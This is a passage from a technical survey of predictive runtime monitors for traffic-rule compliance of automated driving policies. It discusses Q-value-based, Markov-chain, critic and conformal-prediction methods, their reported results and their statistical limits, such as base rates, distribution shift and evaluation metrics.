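These scores count violations already under way as well as new ones. A driver who is speeding now will probably still be speeding in four seconds, so detecting the current violation is enough to predict the later one. This is probably why the speed-limit scores were the highest and hardly fell as the prediction horizon grew. A predictive monitor has to recognise violations before they begin. Testing that would require scoring only the cases in which the vehicle still complies at the moment of prediction.

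The networks were trained on human driving, so they would not carry over to a learned policy, but the method would still apply because it needs only the trace. Engineers could let the policy drive in simulation for as long as necessary and collect violations faster than Gressenbuch and Althoff did.

### Using the policy's own estimates

Unlike a human driver, a reinforcement-learning policy provides a running estimate of how well the drive is going. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) builds a monitor on these estimates for policies trained by Q-learning. The monitor reads $Q(s,a)$, the total reward that the critic expects after action $a$ in state $s$, but does not need the policy's inputs or network weights.

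The first step groups similar states. The monitor divides each Q-value by a fixed number $d$ and rounds the result up to a whole number. Two states belong to the same group if these whole numbers match for every action, so a larger $d$ gives coarser groups. Suppose there are three actions and $d$ is 0.2. A state with the values 3.31, 3.05 and 3.42 and a state with the values 3.25, 3.15 and 3.50 both become (17, 16, 18), even if the traffic looks quite different. In the motorway test, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups.

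The monitor then keeps a list with one entry per group, set to 1 if the drive has passed through that group and 0 otherwise. At every step, the monitor feeds the list to a random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a different random sample of recorded drives. The trees' average output serves as the probability that the current drive will end in a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose a random forest because it is fast, taking a few milliseconds per prediction.

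The alarm does not depend on the average alone. If $\bar X$ is the average over $m$ trees and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the monitor calculates

$$\bar X\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

and raises the alarm when the upper end reaches 50%. With an average of 44%, a standard deviation of 40 percentage points and 100 trees, the upper end is 51.8%, so the alarm goes off. With 400 trees and the same average and spread, it is 47.9% and there is no alarm. The interval therefore measures how precisely the forest has calculated its average. It does not measure how likely the forest is to be wrong about the drive.

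Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on three simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs each. In Cart-Pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart and must not let the cart stray too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to gain momentum to climb out of a valley without crossing the left edge. In the third task, the policy drives on a three-lane motorway for at most 30 steps, and a collision counts as a violation. At each step it can speed up, brake, change lane to either side or do nothing.

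| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Steps left after a correct alarm, on average | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Motorway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |

All the monitored controllers were reinforcement-learning policies, so the motorway row is direct evidence about learned driving policies, although it comes from a simple simulation. The monitor's results in that row are also by far the weakest. It missed a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe the predictions as coming about halfway through a run. For the collisions that the monitor caught, that was after about four steps, with three left, and sometimes only one. Whether three steps are enough to avoid a collision depends on how long a step lasts and how hard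 the vehicle can brake.

Other settings made little difference to this. Raising the alarm on the average instead of the upper end cut false alarms on the motorway from 46 to 40 and left an average of 2.9 steps before the violation. Another version, in which the list recorded how often the drive had passed through each group, left an average of four steps but caused 67 false alarms.

In one drive, the policy moved to the right-hand lane, where it earned a small extra reward, and sped up to pass the other traffic. A slower vehicle then appeared ahead. The estimated probability of a violation began to rise at step 12 and exceeded 50% at step 14, while the ego vehicle was still closing in. It later hit the vehicle in front.

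### What the Q-values leave out

Engineers could use the same method for a traffic rule by labelling the recorded drives according to whether they violate the rule formula instead of whether they contain a collision. However, Q-values estimate reward, so they reflect a rule only if breaking it affects the reward. The Tartu policies described earlier received no penalty for ignoring a stop line. The Q-values of such a policy may be the same whether or not the vehicle is about to break the rule, and SMARLA would then put both situations in the same group. SMARLA may therefore work less well for rules that the reward omits, which are the rules for which an independent check would be most useful.

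The list also loses the order of events. Stopping before entering an intersection produces the same entries as stopping after entering it, but only the first obeys the stop sign. The list also fills up over time because an entry never returns to 0. After an hour on the road, the vehicle may have passed through nearly all 136 groups, and the list would contain almost no information about the current situation. The tests did not expose this problem because motorway runs lasted at most 30 steps. A monitor for long drives would have to restart the list regularly or cover only the last few seconds.

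Finally, the method requires a small set of discrete actions. A policy that outputs any acceleration between −4 and +4 m/s² has no finite list of Q-values, but engineers can divide the range into steps if a critic can score each one.

### Warning times from a learned Markov chain

ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from recorded drives and needs no values from inside the policy. Wang and colleagues take the predicates in the rule, such as "amber light ahead" and "stopped", and define one state for each combination of true and false. The transition probability $P(s'\mid s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ that led directly to $s'$.

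The probability $h(s)$ of eventually breaking the rule from state $s$ then follows from a set of equations. It is 1 in the violation state, 0 in any state from which the violation state is unreachable, and otherwise

$$h(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,h(s').$$

Suppose a car approaching a red light is either braking or not. At each step, a car that is braking continues to brake with probability 0.9, stops with probability 0.099 and crosses the line with probability 0.001. Its probability of a violation is therefore $0.001/0.1=1\%$. A car that is not yet braking stays that way with probability 0.9, starts to brake with probability 0.09 and crosses the line with probability 0.01. For this car, the result is

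$$h=\frac{0.09\cdot 0.01+0.01}{0.1}=10.9\%.$$

The prediction is 10.9% whether the car is 80 metres from the line or 10, because the states don't include distance. Adding the predicate "within 30 metres of the line" would distinguish the two cases. A Markov chain assumes that the future depends only on the current state, and Wang and colleagues call this assumption a main threat to their results. For rules with a deadline, they add the countdown described earlier to the state.

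ProbGuard's results come from tests on Apollo rather than on a reinforcement-learning policy. The table shows the average warning times, in seconds, for ProbGuard and REDriver, the monitor that checks Apollo's planned trajectory, in seven scenarios. ProbGuard's thresholds are probabilities of a violation, and REDriver's are robustness margins.

| Rule | ProbGuard, above 70% | ProbGuard, above 50% | ProbGuard, above 30% | REDriver, 0.4 | REDriver, 0.8 | REDriver, 1.2 |
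|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within 10 s at an amber light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 0 | 15.84 |
| Stop within 0.2 s when close to a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| The same rule, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
| The same rule, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
| Never collide, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
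| Never collide, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| Stop within 20 s in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The longest warnings come from settings that raise too many false alarms to be useful in practice. Wang and colleagues also ran ProbGuard on drives without any violation. It raised no false alarms at the 70% threshold, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at the 50% threshold and 100% at the 30% threshold, which produced the 38.66-second warning. REDriver has a similar problem at a margin of 1.2, because many valid trajectories have a robustness of exactly 1 and so fall below the margin.

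Four of the seven warnings in the first column came more than six seconds ahead, which is more than enough for the stop-line example, where the car needed 1.75 seconds. The other three came less than a second ahead. Wang and colleagues count all seven as successful predictions, but a 0.01-second warning is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds ProbGuard takes to calculate it.

The 15.84-second warning is suspicious for a different reason. The rule requires the car to stop within 10 seconds once there is an amber light and a stop line ahead. If the violation occurs when those 10 seconds run out, the alarm came almost six seconds before they began, when the car did not yet have to stop. In the first red-light scenario, the deadline is 0.2 seconds, and the alarm came more than 13 seconds before that deadline.

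The way Wang and colleagues built the chains probably explains this. They took the scenarios from a tool that generates violations and learned a separate chain from 30 drives of each one. If most drives in a scenario end in a violation, the predicted probability of a violation is high from the first state onwards, whatever the car is doing. REDriver's strictest setting produced the same 15.84 seconds, which suggests that both monitors may have raised the alarm at the start of the drive. Such a result shows that the chain can identify a scenario it was trained on, but the warning could be much shorter on an unfamiliar road.

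Thirty drives are also fewer than the method's theory requires. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 drives to be 95% sure that an estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. They say they were testing whether the warnings are useful with little data, not certifying the chains. Even 1,016 drives would only cover errors from limited sampling. They would not help if the predicates omitted something important, such as the distance to the line.

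Rare violations are also a problem because the chain gives a path from a safe state towards a violation zero probability if no recorded drive took it. Laplace smoothing, a standard remedy, adds one to the count of every permitted transition. This doesn't work well for driving because a car stays in the same state for a long time. Suppose the car leaves a state with a probability of 0.001 per step and never breaks the rule from there. If smoothing adds a 0.0001 probability of a violation, one in eleven departures in the model leads to a violation, and the estimated risk rises from zero to 9%. Wang and colleagues therefore used the plain counts for driving, so their predictions miss any violation that doesn't appear in the recordings.

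### Rules without a formula

All these monitors learn from labels, which do not have to come from a formula. SMARLA, for example, trains its random forest on collision labels, without temporal logic. The same approach could help with rules that are hard to write in temporal logic, such as following a police officer's hand signals. People, or a model that interprets images, could mark where the vehicle disobeyed in recorded drives, and a classifier could learn from those labels.

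Without a formula, such a monitor would have no robustness values as inputs, and engineers could not calculate afterwards whether an alarm was right. They would have to ask people again, and those people may disagree. It therefore seems sensible to use learned labels only for the parts of a rule that are hard to define. For example, a classifier could detect whether an officer is signalling the car to stop, and an ordinary formula could then require the car to stop within a set time.

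### The critic as a predictor

With the right reward, a critic calculates the same probability as the Markov chain. Suppose the reward is −1 at the first violation, when the episode ends, and 0 at every other step. If the violation occurs after $T$ steps, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where drives without a violation count as zero. If $\gamma$ is 1, the value is simply minus the probability of a violation. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a certain violation 20 steps ahead has a value of −0.36, the same as a 36% chance of an immediate one. Discounting therefore mixes up how likely a violation is and how soon it will come.

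Unlike the chain, a critic can use the full observation instead of a few predicates, and it can generalise to situations that nobody has recorded. It can also account for what happens after a plan ends, which is why Huang and colleagues used one as the cost function of a planner with a horizon of only 2 seconds.

They illustrate the benefit with a sign that prohibits overtaking. Suppose the ego vehicle is passing a lorry at 30 m/s as it approaches the sign, and needs 80 metres to drop back and return to its lane. A 2-second plan covers 60 metres at that speed, so it ends before the sign and passes the check until the vehicle is 60 metres away. If the vehicle has not begun dropping back 80 metres before the sign, every plan over the next 20 metres passes the check even though the vehicle can no longer comply.

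A critic can learn from earlier drives that overtaking at this point leads to a violation. Huang and colleagues show this with a map of the critic's values along the road. The values respond to the sign from about 70 metres away, compared with 50 metres for the baseline.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the baseline's detection range was set to 50 metres, while the critic's input includes signs up to 100 metres away. Some or all of the difference may therefore come from the critic's longer range rather than from learned foresight. A fair comparison would give both the same range. The extra 20 metres also provide only two-thirds of a second more warning at 30 m/s. In the example above, a response at 70 metres would still come 10 metres too late.

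The value reflects expected progress as well as expected violations, because the reward includes both. A low value can mean that a violation is coming or that the vehicle is stuck behind a lorry. To distinguish these cases, a monitor would need a separate critic trained without the reward for progress.

Even a reward based only on robustness can rank two futures wrongly. Suppose the critic adds up the robustness at each step, without discounting:

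| Robustness at five successive steps | Sum | Lowest value | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 | no |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | yes |

The critic gives the first future a higher score because large margins at four steps outweigh the violation at the third step. The "always" formula scores each future by its lowest value, so it ranks the second future higher.

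Whether the critic actually prevented violations remains unknown. Huang and colleagues report value maps, the average reward and the explained variance, but neither version of their paper says how often the vehicle broke a rule with and without the critic. The explained variance is

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the reward the vehicle went on to collect and $V$ the critic's estimate. It can be high even if the critic misses every violation. If differences in progress cause 90% of the variance in the reward and violations cause the rest, independently of progress, a critic that predicts only progress scores 0.9.

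The vehicle in this study followed a planner, so the result also provides little evidence of how well a critic predicts a learned policy's behavior. A critic's estimates apply to the driver it was trained on. To monitor a finished policy, engineers could train a new critic on that policy's drives, with a reward that depends only on the rule formula. They could then check its predictions against the violations that followed.

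### What the critic has to remember

A critic that receives only the current traffic as input cannot predict violations of a rule that depends on the past. For example, a rule may require a car to move off within 10 seconds of a light turning green. The scene may look exactly the same after one second of waiting as after nine, with a green light, a clear road and a stationary car, but the risk of a violation is much higher after nine.

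Suppose the policy moves off with a probability of 20% in each second. When the light turns green, the probability that it misses the 10-second deadline is $0.8^{10}=10.7\%$. If it is still waiting with one second left, the probability is 80%. A critic that receives only the current scene and is trained to minimise squared error outputs the average over all the moments at which cars were waiting, which is 24% when checked once a second. This estimate is more than twice the true risk at the start and less than a third of it with one second left. More training data would not correct these errors.

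The solution is to give the critic the monitor's countdown as an input. Together, the scene and the countdown contain the information needed to evaluate the rule, so the critic can learn a separate value for each stage of the wait. A common form of this idea is the reward machine, a small automaton that changes state on events such as "light turns green" and "car moves off". The reward depends on the automaton's state as well as the current action, and both the policy and the critic receive that state as input.

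For signal temporal logic, the memory may have to contain numbers as well as stages. The exemption in R_G1 requires the time since the last cut-in began. The robustness of "always" requires the lowest value so far, which also offers a way to correct the ranking in the table above. If $\rho_t$ is the robustness at step $t$ and $m_t$ is the lowest value up to that step, the reward can be

$$r_t=m_t-m_{t-1}.$$

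This reward is zero unless the vehicle sets a new low. When the critic adds up the rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final low minus the initial one. If both drives in the table start with $m_0=0.5$, the sums are −0.6 and −0.4, so the critic now ranks the compliant drive higher. The cancellation is exact only when there is no discounting and the critic has access to the lowest value so far.

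A limited time window needs more memory than that. To track the highest value over the last 3 seconds, a monitor that checks every 0.2 seconds has to keep up to 16 recent values, because the current maximum will eventually drop out of the window. With many rules, the critic's input becomes long and training takes more data.

A recurrent network can in principle learn what to remember, but only from the history it receives. Gressenbuch and Althoff's networks receive 1.6 seconds of history, while the exemption after a cut-in lasts 3 seconds. If another car began to cut in 2.5 seconds ago, the movements in that history no longer show when it started. The robustness of the whole rule still reflects the start of the cut-in, because the monitor calculates robustness from the longer trace. Using this value as an input therefore gives the network information from before its 1.6-second window.

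## How far a warning can be trusted

All the predictive monitors described so far can be wrong, because they rely on predicted trajectories, trained classifiers or counts from recorded drives. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin that is large enough in a chosen share of drives. It works with any predictor, but a poor one needs a larger margin.

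### Turning past errors into a margin

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply the method to rule formulas. They record complete runs of a controller and use some of them to train a network that predicts the rest of a trajectory from its beginning. The other runs serve for calibration:

1. Stop each calibration run at time $t$, let the network predict the rest, and calculate the robustness of the rule formula on the predicted trajectory.
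2. Subtract the robustness of the trajectory that actually followed. A positive difference means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort these errors and take the $p$-th smallest as the margin $C$, where $p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, $K$ is the number of calibration runs and $\delta$ the allowed error.
4. In a new drive, predict the robustness at the same time $t$ and subtract $C$. If the result is positive, certify the drive as compliant.

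With 200 calibration runs and an allowed error of 5%, $p$ is $\lceil 201\cdot 0.95\rceil=191$, so the margin is the 191st smallest error. If the new drive comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 201st among all the errors. The probability that it is no larger than the 191st smallest calibration error is therefore at least 191/201, or 95.02%. Using the 190th would guarantee only 94.5%, which is below the required 95%.

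The argument doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed, but it requires at least 19 calibration runs for an allowed error of 5% and at least 99 for 1%. With fewer, $p$ exceeds the number of runs and the margin is infinite.

Suppose the rule is to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre, and calibration gave a margin of 0.4 metres. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Largest deviation predicted | Predicted robustness | After subtracting the margin | Result |
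|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 m | +0.60 | +0.20 | certified |
| 2.00 m | +0.25 | −0.15 | not certified |

In the second case, the network still predicts that the car will obey the rule, so a missing certificate does not necessarily mean that the network predicts a violation. To predict violations with the same confidence, engineers would calibrate a margin for the opposite error (actual minus predicted robustness) and raise the alarm only if the predicted robustness plus that margin is negative. Some drives would then get neither a certificate nor an alarm.

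The margin applies to the whole formula, so it doesn't show which part of the rule is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect version that does. It puts a margin around every predicted future state and calculates the worst robustness within those margins. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, it divides that 5% among all the future steps. In a test on a simulated F-16 with a conventional autopilot, there were 200 steps, so each got 0.025%. The margin at every step was then the largest error observed, even with 5,680 calibration runs.

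### Two lane-keeping networks

Lindemann and colleagues tested the direct version in CARLA on two neural networks that steer a car through a long 180-degree left turn. One had learned to imitate an expert. The other used a control barrier function, learned from expert demonstrations, which restricts the steering to commands that keep the car within safe limits. The starting position varied, and random noise disturbed the controls.

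For each controller, 700 of 1,000 runs trained the predictor, 200 calibrated the margin and 100 tested it. The predictor forecast the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. It made one forecast per run, at a fixed time step when the car was in the bend. This was step 273 for the imitation learner and step 190 for the other controller, which put both cars at about the same place.

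Two rules took effect after 10 seconds of driving. The first required the car to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre. Under the second, a car that strayed by 1.25 metres or more had to return to less than 1.25 metres from the centre within five seconds, then stay there for the next five. Both rules used the same predictor, and only the margin had to be recalculated.

| Controller and rule | Test runs in which the margin was large enough | Test runs without a wrong certificate |
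|---|---|---|
| Imitation learner, stay within 2.25 m | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Barrier function, stay within 2.25 m | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Imitation learner, return to the centre | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Barrier function, return to the centre | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

The result of 92 successes in 100 runs is consistent with the guarantee. If the true rate is 95%, about one such test in eight will show 92 or fewer. The true rate also depends on which 200 runs were in the calibration set, and it usually falls between about 92% and 98%. Strictly, the guarantee requires a new calibration set for every drive, which nobody would collect in practice.

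The last column is less informative than it looks because runs without any certificate also count as successes, so a monitor that never certified anything would score 100.

Neither controller was trained with reinforcement learning. The method would also work for a reinforcement-learning policy, since it needs only recorded runs of the system it monitors, but the size of the margin would not carry over. The margin would probably be larger in traffic, because the test had no other road users to predict.

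### What the guarantee leaves open

The 95% is an average over all runs. Suppose 90% of drives are on dry roads and 10% on wet ones. A margin that is large enough in 99% of the dry drives and 59% of the wet ones meets the target exactly, but it fails in about four out of ten wet drives. Engineers can calibrate separately for wet roads if they have enough wet drives, but they cannot do this for every combination of conditions.

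The guarantee also holds only at the time chosen in advance, whereas a monitor on the road repeats its check many times. With 20 independent checks and a 5% error each, at least one would be wrong in 64% of drives. Successive predictions usually have similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but the 5% still wouldn't apply to the whole drive. It is unclear what a fixed time means outside a test track, though for a red light, engineers could calibrate at the moment when the car is 60 metres from the stop line.

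Finally, the new drive has to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Denser traffic, a different city or retraining the policy can break this condition. An intervention by the monitor, such as braking, also breaks it, because the calibration runs only show what happens when the policy keeps driving.

### Allowing for changed conditions

If engineers can limit how much conditions change, they can enlarge the margin to match. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume a known upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance between the old and new distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most 2 percentage points, the event "the error exceeds the margin" can become at most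 2 points more likely. Calibrating for a 3% error therefore guarantees 5% under the new conditions. In general, the rank becomes

$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)\rceil.$$

With 200 runs and an allowed error of 5%, a shift of 2 points moves the margin from the 191st smallest error to the 195th, and a shift of 4 points moves it to the 199th. Once the shift reaches 5 points, no finite margin is enough, however many runs there are.

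Small physical changes can use up this allowance. In one test, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the altitude of a simulated F-16 trajectory, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They allowed for a shift of 14.2 points, which was possible only because they aimed for 80% coverage instead of 95%. The enlarged margin achieved 80% coverage, but the ordinary margin did not.

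Engineers also have to find out how large the shift is. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for a simulated robot arm with a programmed controller, using 800 runs under each set of conditions. Engineers with 800 runs from the new conditions could recalibrate on them instead. The method is more useful when they have a defensible limit on the shift from another source, such as earlier comparisons between the simulator and the road. Neither test involved a learned driving policy.

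### Guarantees for a whole drive

To cover every moment of a drive, engineers can calibrate on the largest error in each run instead of the error at one time. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) measured the drawback of this on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic. Each scene lasts 8.8 seconds. The monitor uses a network to estimate the robustness of each condition from small bird's-eye images drawn from the recordings, rather than from the vehicles' positions and speeds.

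The rules concern only the last fraction of a second or so, which means that the margin covers errors in perception, not in forecasting. With 1,066 calibration scenes and an allowed error of 10%, one version of the monitor certified these shares of time steps:

| Rule | Steps that truly complied | Certified, guarantee for one random time | Certified, guarantee for the whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
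| Front clear for the last 0.4 s | 100% | 96.9% | 64.1% |
| Front clear for the last 1.6 s | 100% | 85.5% | 40.7% |
| Three safety-critical conditions for the last 0.4 s | 34% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

A single bad moment sets the error for its whole scene, so the margin for the first rule grew nearly eightfold. Another version of the monitor, which estimates only the current values and stores them, did better under the stricter guarantee. It certified 75.4% and 65.5% for the two front-clearance rules, but it also certified nothing for the combined rule. A monitor that certifies so little would trigger the fallback almost constantly. The test used recorded traffic, so it doesn't show how the monitor would perform in situations a learned policy gets into.

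Both approaches limit wrong certificates. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) limits false alarms instead. Its method needs no calibration runs, and the limit holds no matter when the alarm goes off. The monitor tests a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that gives each state a number. The number is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and inside the region its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold and $B$ is 0.04 at the start, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most 4%.

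A learned certificate may be wrong, so the monitor bets against it. It starts with a score $M_0=1$ and multiplies it at each step:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\,\big(1+\lambda_t\,(B_{t+1}-B_t)\big).$$

Because the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on what has already happened, none of these bets has a positive expected gain if the certificate is valid. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without going into debt, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A monitor that raises an alarm at a score of 20 will therefore raise a false one in at most 5% of runs where the certificate is valid, however often it checks.

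The stake's size affects how quickly the monitor detects a problem. With a stake of $1/B_t$, the score is $B_t/B_0$. If $B$ starts at 0.04, the alarm comes when $B$ reaches 0.8. If $B$ starts at 0.1, the alarm comes only when $B$ reaches 2, and the system may have left the safe region by then. Cao and colleagues use an adaptive stake that drops to zero while $B$ has recently been falling. If $B$ falls from 0.1 to 0.03 and then climbs back, the score loses little during the fall and grows from the low point.

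The adaptive version was tested on a system with a valid certificate, using 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states. Even from the worst starting state, it raised a false alarm in only 0.9% of runs, below the 5% limit.

However, an alarm means that the certificate's condition no longer appears to hold, not necessarily that a violation is approaching. In another test system, added noise made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none of those runs left the safe region. Conversely, a system can leave the region without an alarm if the condition still appears to hold. To use the method for a traffic rule, engineers would need a barrier certificate for that rule.

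The 5% limit also applies to each run separately, so a car could raise a false alarm on one drive in twenty. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 drives below 5%, the monitor could allow 0.05% per drive, but the score would then have to reach 2,000 instead of 20.

### Why rare violations defeat good classifiers

Suppose a classifier raises the alarm in 95% of the time steps that violate a rule and in 1% of those that comply. Whether its alarms are worth acting on depends on how common violations are. The human drivers in Gressenbuch and Althoff's motorway data violated the safe-distance rule in 11.47% of time steps and the rule against unnecessary braking in 0.02%. Over a million time steps, the same classifier would produce these results:

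| | Safe distance | Unnecessary braking |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in violation | 114,700 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 108,965 | 190 |
| False alarms | 8,853 | 9,998 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 92% | 2% |

The false-alarm rate for unnecessary braking would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02% before half the alarms were correct. At ten checks a second, a 1% rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

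Testing a monitor on a policy that crashes often can make its alarms look more reliable than they would be with a safer policy. In tests of SMARLA on a simulated motorway, the reinforcement-learning policy it monitored crashed in 59 of 1,000 runs, and 40 of the monitor's 86 alarms were correct. If a better policy crashed in one run out of 1,000 and the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

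Balancing the training data makes a network overstate the probability of a violation. Violations make up 40% of Gressenbuch and Althoff's balanced training set. If they occur in only 0.02% of time steps in practice, an output of 50% from a network that is well calibrated on that set corresponds to a real probability of 0.03%, and an output of 99% corresponds to about 3%. Engineers can correct for this with Bayes' rule if they know the real violation rate.

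Conformal guarantees have a similar weakness. An allowed error of 5% means that at most 5% of *all* runs receive a certificate and then break the rule. If the policy breaks the rule in only 2% of runs, a monitor that certifies every run meets this standard. For a violation that occurs in one run out of 10,000, the guarantee is useful only if the allowed error is below 1 in 10,000, which requires at least 10,000 calibration runs.

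In the Waymo test, one safety-critical condition held in 96% of time steps. The version of the monitor in the table above certified 85% of the steps as meeting the condition, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct. The other 1.5% were wrong, and they covered nearly a third of all the steps that violated the condition. Hoxha and colleagues report that the monitor met its 90% guarantee on every rule, including this one.

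### What counts as a correct warning

A monitor's detection rate also depends on whether the evaluation counts time steps or violations, because counting time steps gives long violations more weight. A drive recorded ten times a second might include 20 seconds of speeding and half a second of crossing a red light. A monitor that detects all the speeding but misses the red light finds 200 of the 205 violating time steps, or 98%, but only one of the two violations.

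Counting time steps also misrepresents false alarms. One alarm that lasts three seconds and 30 separate alarms of a tenth of a second each both produce 30 false time steps, but if each alarm triggers the brakes, a passenger feels one brake application in the first case and 30 jolts in the second. Counting each continuous alarm and each continuous violation once is closer to what people experience, although engineers then have to decide how early an alarm can come and still count for a particular violation.

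Written in terms of counts, the F2 score that Gressenbuch and Althoff used is

$$F_2=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct alarms, $FN$ the number of missed violations and $FP$ the number of false alarms. One missed violation therefore counts as much as four false alarms. That may be reasonable for a warning light. If the alarm triggers full braking on a motorway, a false alarm can cause a crash, while the violation it was meant to prevent may have been a slightly short gap. For a likely collision, a ratio of four to one is probably far too low.

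F2 scores are also hard to compare across rules, because part of any difference may reflect how often drivers break each rule. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the classifier in the table above has an F2 of 0.94 for safe distance and 0.09 for unnecessary braking.

An evaluation also may not measure whether a warning leaves time to react. Wang and colleagues, for example, counted ProbGuard's 0.01-second warning as a successful prediction. The time needed includes the monitor's calculation and varies with the rule and the speed, so an evaluation should compare each warning with the time needed in that situation. It should also limit how early a warning can count, because otherwise a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every drive would get a perfect score.

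Cao and colleagues observed late alarms in a test on a robot arm. The controller was $\pi_{0.5}$, a learned model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. In some runs, the arm left its permitted area within 35 to 39 time steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence for an alarm.

### When the monitor removes the evidence

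Once a monitor can intervene, it is hard to tell whether its alarms were correct. If it brakes before a red light and the car stops, the alarm may have prevented a violation, or the policy may have been about to brake anyway. The recording looks the same in both cases. If engineers label such drives as compliant and train the next predictor on them, that predictor learns that the situations before an alarm are harmless.

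In tests, the solution is to run each starting situation both with and without the intervention. Cao and colleagues did this with the robot arm, using ten starting states for each of three tasks and six faults, 180 runs in all. Without an intervention, the arm left its permitted area in 83 runs. With a protective stop at the alarm, it left in 19. The number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. This loss was small mainly because the faults had already ruined most of the runs.

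The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 runs, and the comparison implies that at least 54 of those 137 would have stayed inside the area. The alarms in these runs are false if an alarm is supposed to predict an exit, but correct if it is supposed to detect a fault, because all 180 runs had a fault.

The monitor was made more sensitive early in each run, which weakened its theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although it raised no alarms in fault-free runs. With the standard setting, the stop left 40 unsafe runs instead of 19. The controller was a learned policy, but a car in traffic cannot safely stop at any moment the way a stationary arm can by locking its joints.

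Engineers cannot repeat the same situation on a road. They can let the monitor record its alarms without acting on them while a safety driver supervises, but the driver will intervene in the most dangerous cases, so those outcomes will be missing. They can also reconstruct the traffic at the moment of the alarm in a simulator and run the policy from that point many times. This estimates how often a violation would have followed, provided the simulated drivers behave realistically.

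### Estimating how rare a violation is

To judge how far to trust an alarm, we need to know how often the policy breaks the rule, and ordinary simulation takes many runs to estimate this when violations are rare. If a policy breaks a rule in 5 out of 100,000 runs, it takes about two million runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) reduces the number of runs by restarting simulations from the situations that came closest to a violation.

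The method ranks 250 simulated runs by the robustness of the rule formula. It discards the 25 safest and sets a threshold at the robustness that separates them from the rest. To replace each discarded run, it copies a random surviving run up to the moment when that run's robustness first fell below the threshold, then simulates the remainder again with new random disturbances. The next round therefore starts with 250 runs that all came closer to a violation than the threshold. This repeats until the threshold reaches zero.

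Each round keeps 90% of the runs, so the estimated probability of a violation is

$$\hat p=0.9^{M}\cdot q,$$

where $M$ is the number of rounds and $q$ the share of the final runs that violate the rule. A probability of 0.2% takes about 59 rounds. That is roughly 1,500 partial simulations in addition to the first 250 runs. A monitor that updates the robustness at every time step makes this efficient, because the program can look up when a run first crossed the threshold without evaluating the whole formula again.

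Innes and Ramamoorthy tested the method on a four-second motorway scenario in which the ego vehicle has to change lanes to avoid an obstacle while other vehicles merge. The only randomness came from simulated errors of a lidar detector. The rules were four of those that Maierhofer and colleagues had formalized. The table compares the average estimate over five repetitions with the result of 100,000 ordinary simulations:

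| Rule | 100,000 ordinary runs | Adaptive splitting | 250 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0 |
| Preserve traffic flow | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0 |

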